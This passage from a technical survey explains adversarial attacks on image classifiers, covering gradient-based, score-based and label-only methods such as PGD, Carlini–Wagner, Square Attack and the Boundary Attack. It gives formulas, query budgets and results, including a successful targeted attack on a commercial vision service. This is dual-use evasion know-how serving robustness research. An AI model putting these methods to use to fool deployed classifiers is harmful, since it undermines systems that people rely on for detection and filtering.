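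Examples from the iterated attacks survived printing and photographing less often than FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels, this process undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples, 40% of those from the iterated attack and 72% of those aimed at the least likely class. The researchers suggest that the iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily.

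Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes the iterated attack. It is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. After each step, the attacker projects the result, moving it to the nearest point within the budget. For ℓ∞, this is the clipping already described. For ℓ2, the attacker steps along ∇L/‖∇L‖₂ and, if the perturbation δ is longer than ε, multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂ to reduce its length to ε. A further clip keeps the pixels valid.

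Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image, and most later work does the same. Each run climbs to a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss further, and another start may lead to a higher one. The attacker can therefore run PGD several times and keep the best result. The total number of gradient computations is the number of steps multiplied by the number of starts.

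Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD.

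They also used PGD for defence, by training networks on adversarial examples. FGSM alone cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could not lower it much further. The differences between attacks are clearer on the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy at ε = 0.3 is shown in the table.

| Attack on the trained MNIST network | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy left |
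|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels, a network trained in the same way kept 56% accuracy under FGSM and 46% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

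### DeepFool

FGSM and PGD try to maximize the classifier's loss within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, usually measured in ℓ2. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced the method in *DeepFool* to measure the robustness of large networks, arguing that there was no effective way to do so on large datasets. They reported that it outperformed the attacks then available.

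It also starts from the linear case. With two classes, the distance from x to the boundary is |g(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest way there is straight along w:

δ = −g(x) · w/‖w‖₂²

A deep network has many classes and curved boundaries, so DeepFool approximates each boundary by a flat one and repeats the calculation after each move. Let z_0 be the logit of the current label and z_k that of another class. In each round, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out, the attacker computes for every k

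w_k = ∇z_k(x) − ∇z_0(x), and the distance |z_k(x) − z_0(x)|/‖w_k‖₂

and then moves to the nearest of these flat boundaries. The attack stops as soon as the label changes.

The class with the nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for fox and 1 for dog. If the gradient of the cat–fox difference has length 4, the fox boundary is about 2/4 = 0.5 away. If the gradient of the cat–dog difference has length 10, the dog boundary is about 4/10 = 0.4 away, so DeepFool moves the input toward it.

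Each round needs a gradient for every class that the attacker considers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but attackers usually consider only the ten or so with the highest scores. Three rounds would then take about 30 gradient evaluations, which is few for a search of this kind. To extend the method to ℓ∞, the attacker divides by ‖w_k‖₁ and steps along sign(w_k).

DeepFool is an untargeted attack, and it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation. The classifier's decision boundaries curve, so the one that looks nearest from the original image may not be the nearest. The attack also stops at the first wrong label, without searching for a smaller perturbation.

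### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also searched for the smallest perturbation, but more slowly and thoroughly. Their attack is targeted and has ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions, of which the ℓ2 version is the best known.

The difficulty is the condition that the classifier must output the label t. A label changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues had dealt with this in 2013 by adding the cross-entropy for the wanted label to a penalty on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner used a margin between logits instead:

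f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Suppose the logits are 9 for cat, 7 for fox and 4 for dog, and the attacker wants "dog". The margin is the highest other logit minus the dog logit, here 9 − 4 = 5. It is zero when the two tie and negative once "dog" wins. The constant κ sets how far the target should win by. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used, f stops falling at the tie, and after that the attacker only needs to make the perturbation smaller. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5.

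The attacker also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by a change of variables. They wrote the altered image as

x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

where v can be any list of real numbers. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary optimiser can then search over v without any constraint. The full problem is

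minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′) over v

The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a wrong label. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is almost unchanged, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger perturbation than it needs. The attacker therefore runs a binary search over c, repeating the whole optimization with a higher value after a failure and a lower value after a success, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any run.

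The attack therefore takes a lot of computation. With nine values of c and 1,000 steps for each, it needs 9,000 gradient evaluations per image, compared with one for FGSM and perhaps 30 for DeepFool.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms need extra steps. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so the optimiser would shrink that change while others grew. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold whenever all the changes fitted under it. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly until it failed. After each successful run, they found the pixels that contributed least to the attack and held them at their original values from then on.

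The original experiments changed MNIST digits of each class into every other class. The paper describes almost all the ℓ2 results as visually indistinguishable from the unmodified digits.

The smallest perturbation that fools the classifier leaves the image almost exactly on the decision boundary. Saving it as an ordinary image file rounds every pixel value to a whole number, which can move the image back to the correct side. A larger κ moves the image farther past the boundary, so rounding is less likely to undo the attack.

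### The choice of loss and the step size

In attacks with a fixed budget, an attacker can also run PGD on the margin instead of the cross-entropy, as Mądry and colleagues did in some of their tests. The cross-entropy has two weaknesses as a goal for an attack.

The gradient can vanish when the classifier is very confident. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit z_k is the score p_k, minus 1 if k is the true class. When the true class has a score near 1 and the others have scores near 0, all these derivatives are close to zero. If the true class's logit leads by 20 in a two-class problem, its score is only about two parts in a billion below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the score rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient may then be exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD steps don't change the image. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has the same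 effect without changing any predicted labels. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model seems robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

The other weakness is that a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean a worse answer. Suppose the classifier gives one altered image a score of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of two other classes. The classifier is still right, and the loss is 0.92. If it gives another altered image 0.45 for the true class and 0.50 for a wrong class, it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that only maximises the cross-entropy would select the first image.

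*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a further loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i)/(z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator is the difference between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both in the same proportion, so the loss stays the same. The formula needs at least three classes.

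The paper also introduced APGD, or Auto-PGD, which removes the need to choose a step size. In ordinary PGD, if the steps are too long, the search jumps back and forth across the allowed region, and if they are too short, it runs out of steps before it reaches a good maximum. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ region, and checks its progress after certain steps. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often.

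At each check, APGD halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

- fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size didn't change then.

After APGD halves the step size, it returns to the best point it has found, so it explores widely at first and then refines. It also adds momentum by keeping a quarter of the previous move in each new one. The attacker chooses only the number of steps, and 100 steps take about 100 gradient evaluations. The original APGD solves the fixed-budget problem for ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and a later version does so for ℓ1. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard set for testing defences, are versions of APGD.

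The 2020 paper compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which steps of 2ε worked best.

Changing the loss also made a substantial difference. APGD left the models with an average accuracy of 54.0% using the cross-entropy, 49.5% using the margin and 48.5% using DLR. On individual models, though, the margin left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. So even if the 100,000 restarts in 2017 showed that PGD reliably finds nearly the highest cross-entropy within the budget, an attack that maximises a different loss can still fool the model on more images.

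### Undefended classifiers today

Even the simpler iterated attacks succeed almost every time against a classifier without a defence. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255. With full access to ResNet-50, FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of the photographs, iterated FGSM with ten steps on 99.6%, and a version with momentum on 99.9%. Several other variants reached 100%.

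Nine extra gradient evaluations therefore doubled the success rate, which can barely rise further at this budget. The untargeted attack of 2016 was less successful with the same budget, leaving 28% of one sample correctly classified, but it used a different network, different photographs and a different step size.

Good attacks again perform differently when the budget is much tighter or the goal is the smallest perturbation. Newer attacks that seek the smallest perturbation avoid the slow search over c. FMN ("fast minimum-norm", 2021) works like PGD with a budget that changes during the run. At each step, the attacker changes the image to raise the loss and projects the result back within the current budget. If the image now fools the classifier, the attacker reduces the budget slightly; otherwise, the attacker increases it. The budget settles near the distance to the boundary in a single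 run, which may take 100 to 1,000 steps. An earlier attack, DDN ("decoupled direction and norm", 2019), used this idea for ℓ2, while FMN also covers ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

The distances from one run of FMN also give the success rate at every budget, while PGD would need a new run for each.

Shirian and colleagues recently compared FMN with APGD and SLIDE in ℓ1 attacks on undefended models. SLIDE is a form of PGD that changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step. The budget was a total change of 4 for the small CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, on the 0-to-1 scale. In a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, a total of 20 averages only 0.03 of a level per value. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the others in the table.

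| Dataset and classifier | APGD (fixed budget) | SLIDE (fixed budget) | FMN (smallest perturbation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.9% | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.4% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5% | 71.1% | 76.0% |

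FMN roughly matched APGD on four of the six classifiers, did worse on one and did much better on the vision transformer. This makes it competitive with the best fixed-budget attacks. The comparison didn't include DeepFool or the Carlini and Wagner attack. FMN's main advance over the Carlini and Wagner attack is that it needs less computation, since a single run replaces a series of long ones.

APGD's low figure on the vision transformer understates how many images were vulnerable. FMN fooled the classifier more often within the same budget, and APGD did better, at 67.3%, when Shirian and colleagues also limited each single change to 4/255. That extra limit only removes options, so APGD could have used the same perturbations without it but failed to find enough of them.

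## How can an attacker work from confidence scores alone?

An attacker who sees only the scores can calculate the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's score, but can't compute its gradient directly. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient from many queries, and others do without it by trying changes and keeping the ones that help. Researchers compare these attacks mainly by the number of queries they need.

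### Estimating a gradient from outputs

To estimate entry i of the gradient, the attacker submits two copies of the image, one with pixel value i raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered by h:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i, y) − L(x − h·e_i, y)] / (2h)

Here e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This estimate is called a two-sided finite difference. A smaller h gives a more accurate slope in principle, but rounding or noise may then hide the difference between the two losses.

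A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value. An open-box attacker gets the same gradient from a single backward pass. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 image queries at the time. At that price, one gradient would have cost about $450, and a ten-step iterated attack about $4,500.

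The attacker can also change every value at once, along a random direction u:

[L(x + σu, y) − L(x − σu, y)] / (2σ) ≈ ∇L · u

The result is one number, the slope of the loss along u, and σ sets how far the attacker moves the image. Multiplying u by its slope gives a vector that points uphill, because a negative slope reverses u. The attacker repeats this for n directions and averages the results:

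ĝ = (1/(2σn)) Σ [L(x + σu_i, y) − L(x − σu_i, y)] · u_i

Natural evolution strategies (NES), an older method for optimising without gradients, uses this formula with every entry of u drawn from a normal distribution. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied it to image classifiers. As n grows, the errors cancel and ĝ approaches the gradient. (Strictly, it approaches the gradient of the average loss over slightly noisy copies of the image, which is almost the same when σ is small.)

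### How many queries a useful estimate needs

Suppose the image has d values, and the attacker measures the slope along n random directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. If g is the true gradient, the measurements are the n numbers g · u_i, and the attacker can combine them into

ĝ = Σ (g · u_i) u_i

This is the part of g that lies within the measured directions. The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g shows how well the two agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Since ĝ · g = Σ (g · u_i)² = ‖ĝ‖²,

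cosine = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) = ‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

With all d directions, the squares (g · u_i)² would add up to ‖g‖². The directions are random, so each square is ‖g‖²/d on average, and n of them add up to about (n/d)‖g‖². Therefore

cosine ≈ √(n/d)

In a space with this many dimensions, the random directions in NES are nearly perpendicular as long as n is much smaller than d, so the formula holds approximately.

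Reaching a cosine of c therefore takes about c²d directions, or 2c²d queries, so the number of queries for a given cosine is proportional to the number of values in the image. For the photograph, with 150,528 values, a cosine of 0.1 takes about 3,000 queries and a cosine of 0.5 about 75,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, with only 3,072 values, a cosine of 0.1 takes about 60 queries.

A perturbation can change the label even when its cosine with the best perturbation is only about 0.1. For the earlier linear classifier, whose 150,528 weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, the best perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 12.2 lowers the score by 47. Any other perturbation of that length lowers it by 47 times its cosine with the best one. If the score starts at 5, the label changes once the cosine passes 0.11, and reaching that cosine takes about 3,400 queries.

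In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate a gradient estimate has to be to fool real networks. They ran FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05, but kept the correct gradient sign for only a random 20% of the values and chose the other signs at random. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the photographs.

The attacker doesn't need an accurate estimate of the gradient before taking the first step. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, 100 small steps based on 25 directions each would add up to the same perturbation as one step based on 2,500. Because the gradient changes, it is better to spread the queries over many steps and update the estimate at each one.

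### Lowering the cost

*ZOO* (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", introduced an attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. The attacker picks some pixel values, measures their slopes with finite differences and changes those values without first estimating the rest of the gradient. The attack minimises the same kind of objective as the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the paper reports comparable results. However, according to Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, it needs hundreds of thousands of queries on ImageNet.

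The NES attack uses its gradient estimates in PGD, with 50 random noise patterns for each estimate. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues tested it on Inception v3 with 1,000 images and a randomly chosen target label for each. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images and took a median of 11,550 queries. Even if the gradient had stayed constant, an estimate from that many queries would have had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the true gradient.

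They describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation methods. But they didn't test it directly against ZOO, because ZOO minimises an ℓ2 distance and their attack has a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

In the second 2018 paper, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. An attacker therefore needs prior knowledge to use far fewer queries, and they found two useful kinds. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as one.

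The formula for the cosine shows why tiles help. With tiles of k × k pixels, the number of dimensions falls from d to d/k². If the tiled gradient has a cosine of a with the true one, then n directions give

cosine ≈ a · √(nk²/d) = ak · √(n/d)

Tiles therefore help whenever ak is greater than 1. With 4 × 4 tiles, the cosine between the tiled gradient and the true gradient only has to exceed 0.25.

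The resulting attack is called Bandits, after the problem of a gambler who learns only the payout of the slot machine he has just played. The attacker keeps a running guess v of the gradient. At each step, the attacker nudges v in a random direction and in its opposite, tests each version with one query, and corrects v towards the version that raises the loss more. The attacker then moves the image along v.

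With a limit of 10,000 queries, Bandits cut the failure rate of untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3 from 22.2% for NES to 4.6%. The mean number of queries in successful attacks fell from 1,735 to 1,117. This understates the improvement, because the Bandits mean includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed a mean of 703 queries.

### Trying changes and keeping the ones that help

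SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), from the 2019 paper that reported Google's prices, alters an image step by step without calculating a gradient. The attacker starts with a set of perpendicular directions, such as changes to individual pixel values. They pick one at random, add a fixed step along it, and query the model. If the true class's score falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise they try subtracting the step, and if that doesn't lower the score either, they discard the direction permanently. Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

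Because the directions are perpendicular, the size of the perturbation is easy to predict. After T accepted steps of length s, it is

‖δ‖₂ = s√T

With the paper's step length of 0.2, 1,000 accepted steps give an ℓ2 length of about 6.3.

SimBA uses only the sign of each slope. If the loss is close to linear, this lowers the cosine by about a fifth compared with a full estimate from the same directions. But SimBA uses about 1.5 queries per direction instead of 2, so the two approaches are about equally efficient per query.

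The choice of directions can matter more. Guo and colleagues also used smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image, taken from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses. They began with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. Adding or subtracting a step lowered the true class's score for 98% of these patterns, compared with 73% of single pixel values. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the median attack took 582 queries with wave patterns, compared with 944 with pixel values.

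### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used a simpler search that needed fewer queries than earlier attacks. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, the attacker shifts the red, green and blue values by ε, up or down at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position. For each colour, the attacker sets the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or to −ε, again at random, and clips any invalid pixel values.
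3. The attacker queries the model and calculates the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score.
4. If the margin is smaller than the best so far, the new square stays. If not, the attacker restores the previous image.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, with smaller and smaller squares, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

A fixed schedule sets the size of the squares. Suppose the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 image, so each side is 50 pixels long. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The side is 35 pixels after 10 queries, 25 after 50 and 3 after 8,000.

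Each step only requires checking whether one image has a smaller margin than another, which takes a single query and no gradient. In an ℓ∞ attack, a gradient is mainly useful for deciding whether to raise or lower each value, since successful perturbations usually change almost every value by the full ε. Square Attack searches over these choices directly, so every candidate already uses nearly all of the allowed perturbation.

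Square Attack's large steps also protect it against gradient masking. If a defence makes the loss flat or jagged around an image, finite differences over tiny distances give zero or meaningless gradient estimates. Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels by up to 2ε, which is often enough to leave the flat region. This reasoning doesn't cover defences that alter the scores. A later square can also overwrite a bad change, whereas SimBA never returns to a direction.

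The shapes of the changes also matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that convolutional networks, which apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, are particularly sensitive to stripes and to squares of uniform colour.

Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest, so the attack needs a different kind of step. The attacker picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget in the other.

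On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood et al., 2021), a survey of 20 closed-box attacks, notes that Square Attack's success rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was similar to that of PGD, which uses the model's gradient.

The table gives ImageNet results from the papers that introduced Bandits, SimBA and the NES attack. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The rows differ in budget and goal, so only the two untargeted ones, which come from the same experiment, can be safely compared.

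| Attack and year | Goal | Norm and budget | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 2018 | Targeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES, 2018 | Untargeted | ℓ∞, same as Bandits | 77.8% | 1,735 (mean) |
| Bandits, 2018 | Untargeted | ℓ∞, same as NES | 95.4% | 1,117 (mean) |
| SimBA with pixel values, 2019 | Targeted | ℓ2, steps of 0.2 | 100% | 7,038 (median) |
| SimBA with wave patterns, 2019 | Targeted | ℓ2, steps of 0.2 | about 97.5% | 4,854 (median) |

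### Comparisons from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces an attack called RIBA and compares it with SimBA and Square Attack on the same images. All the attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | ImageNet, Inception v3, 0.05 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 0.05 |
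|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.8%; mean 233, median 116 | 84.8%; mean 1,567, median 1,021 | 80.4%; mean 1,154, median 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%; mean 147, median 67 | 99.6%; mean 221, median 31 | 99.9%; mean 204, median 102 |
| RIBA | 100%; mean 107, median 50 | 99.2%; mean 239, median 66 | 100%; mean 311, median 79 |

Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries to fool Inception v3, counting only the images on which it succeeded. A gradient estimated from that many queries would have a cosine similarity of less than 0.01 with the true gradient, so good gradient estimation can't explain the result. It fits better with the idea that convolutional networks are vulnerable to the stripes and squares the attack uses. The median was three times as high on the vision transformer, which processes images differently, although the attack still succeeded almost every time.

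RIBA replaces some of the queries with computation on the attacker's own machine. The attacker trains a very small network, the critic, on all the perturbations tried so far to predict how well a new one would do. A second component, the actor, proposes perturbations and learns from the critic's predictions. After each query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times without contacting the target. For ImageNet, the actor produces perturbations at a resolution of 32 × 32 and the attacker enlarges them, which reduces the number of dimensions much as tiles do.

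RIBA is not clearly the better attack overall. Its clearest advantage was on the CIFAR-10 network, but Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on that network and used the suggested settings for the others. On ImageNet, Square Attack had the lower mean query count on both classifiers, though RIBA did better on the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, with a median of 1,484 queries compared with 2,442.

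Krone and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist perturbations of 8/255. RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD did with 10,000 gradient steps. On this small sample, working without gradients made the attack slower but didn't reduce the number of successes.

SimBA only lowers the true class's score, and the probability it takes away can spread over hundreds of other classes without any of them coming close to becoming the top prediction. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this "class drift". Their remedy is to run the untargeted attack for a few steps, see which wrong class has the highest score, and then raise that class's score for the rest of the attack.

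The new method was tested in 4,500 runs on ImageNet, using 100 images, five classifiers and three attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each attack ran in its normal form, with the new method, and with an "oracle" target, which was the class that the normal attack had eventually reached on the same image. On ResNet-50, the method raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. Square Attack did almost as well with the method as with the oracle target, but this version of the attack was weakened by using cross-entropy loss instead of its usual margin loss.

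Tariolle and Yger also report several cases in which the method failed:

- With its usual margin loss, Square Attack gained nothing. On ResNet-50, with a limit of 15,000 queries, it succeeded on 98.7% of images either way. The margin already includes the score of the strongest wrong class.
- Bandits didn't improve. Its success rate over all five classifiers went from 37% to 34%, and on one of them, VGG-16, it fell from 49% to 41%.
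- On two adversarially trained models, neither the new method nor the oracle target made a significant difference. On the larger model, most images either gave way within 100 iterations or held out to the end, which left few cases where a better direction could help.
- A randomly chosen wrong class made matters much worse. On ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate fell to 14% and that of the weakened Square Attack to 53%.

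The attacker may not need the opening steps. Aiming from the start at the class that came second on the original image worked almost as well, with 79% compared with 80% for SimBA in one test. Attacks that only lower the true class's score should therefore also raise the score of the closest competing class. Open-box attacks improve in a similar way when they use the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

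An attacker can also use scores to guide changes too large for any small norm budget. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a language model to suggest edits to a photograph, such as different weather or a new background, and an image editor to make them. The search combines the edits that lower the margin most, using at most 100 queries. The results can look natural, but anyone comparing them with the originals would see the difference.

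### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks need several times as many queries as untargeted ones. SimBA's median on ImageNet was seven to eight times higher, rising from 944 to 7,038 queries with pixel values and from 582 to 4,854 with wave patterns. The 14% success rate with a random wrong class is further evidence, since that is in effect a targeted attack with the query limit of an untargeted one.

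An untargeted attacker can cross whichever decision boundary is closest, while a targeted attacker must reach one particular class, which may be far away. With 1,000 classes, the target class usually starts with a score close to zero, so early queries also give only a weak signal about which changes raise that score.

### When only the top few scores are visible

Many commercial services return scores for only a few labels. This hardly affects an untargeted SimBA attack, which needs only the true class's score, because that score stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. Computing the margin also requires the runner-up's score.

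A targeted attacker has a bigger problem, because the target label isn't in the list to begin with. Ilyas and colleagues solved this in 2018 by starting from the other end. The attacker begins with an image of the target class, for example a photograph of a dog, and gradually turns it into the image that people are supposed to see. The attacker alternates between two moves:

- clipping the image closer to the desired picture, as far as possible without losing "dog" from the list;
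- using NES to raise the score for "dog", which makes room for the next clip.

The attack ends when the image is within the budget and "dog" is the top label. In the hardest version, where the model returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of ImageNet images. It needed a median of 49,624 queries, over four times as many as when the model returned all the scores.

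They then tried it on Google Cloud Vision, which had no published list of labels and returned a list of varying length with scores that didn't add up to 1. Starting from a picture of a dog, they produced one that looked like a group of skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. "Snow" and "winter" were still on the list. The budget was 0.1, or 25.5 levels, which is large enough to be visible. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one image took about 20,000 queries, or about $30 at Google's 2019 price. An untargeted attack can take far fewer queries if the attacker also has surrogate models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an average of 2.9 per image on the same service.

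In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues found only this attack for partial scores. They adapted Square Attack to the same setting and compared it with the NES version in targeted attacks, with only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack did much better than NES as the number of queries grew, but for most of the query range it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

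With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost every time. An attacker who sees only one score should have a success rate between the two, and the adapted Square Attack did reach just over 30%. An attacker who can see the score can ignore it and run a label-only attack, so SignFlip's lead reflects how little work has gone into methods for partial scores.

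## How can an attacker work from the predicted label alone?

A small change to a photograph usually leaves its predicted label the same, so a finite difference is zero and doesn't show the attacker which direction to move. At the decision boundary, however, a small step in one direction keeps the label and a small step in the opposite direction changes it, so one query there reveals the sign of the slope in the chosen direction.

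Label-only attacks usually start with an image whose predicted label is already wrong for the original, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. The attacker then moves this image towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Because the label is wrong from the start, the attack is almost certain to end with a misclassified image. The final perturbation must also be small enough to be imperceptible, so papers usually report its size after a given number of queries.

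### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective label-only attack on large image networks. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws every pixel value at random until the result gets a wrong label. For a targeted one, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class. Each round then has two moves:

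1. The attacker adds a little random noise and rescales the result so that it is as far from the original as before. This moves the image sideways, along a sphere centred on the original.
2. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again, keeping the step only if the label stays wrong.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. About half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. If the share is much lower, the boundary curves too sharply for moves of that length, so the attacker shortens them. The attacker also shortens the steps towards the original input when too many of them fail, and ends the attack when these steps are close to zero.

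The Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as small as those from open-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than the Carlini and Wagner attack's. But it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

An attacker who only needs a fairly small perturbation can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues used about 10,000 queries to turn a photograph of a Dalmatian into one that people would clearly recognise as a cat but that the classifier still labelled as a Dalmatian.

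### The distance to the boundary in each direction

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because the attacker discards every move that fails. OPT, an attack from 2019, uses the queries to estimate a gradient instead. The attacker looks along a ray from the original image x in some direction θ and defines

g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r · θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

This distance usually changes gradually as the ray turns, so it has a gradient even though the label doesn't. The attacker measures it by binary search between the original and a misclassified point on the ray. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the interval, so locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting interval takes 10 queries. (The search finds a place where the label changes, which isn't always the nearest one.)

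The attacker then turns the ray slightly in n random directions u_i, measures each new distance, and moves θ along

(1/n) Σ [g(θ) − g(θ + u_i)] · u_i

This applies the random-direction estimate from score-based attacks to a distance instead of a loss. The estimate is difficult to compute because every term needs its own binary search.

Sign-OPT (2020) replaces each of these searches with a single query. The attacker tests the point at the current distance g(θ) along the new ray. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction, and u_i gets a weight of +1. Otherwise, u_i gets a weight of −1.

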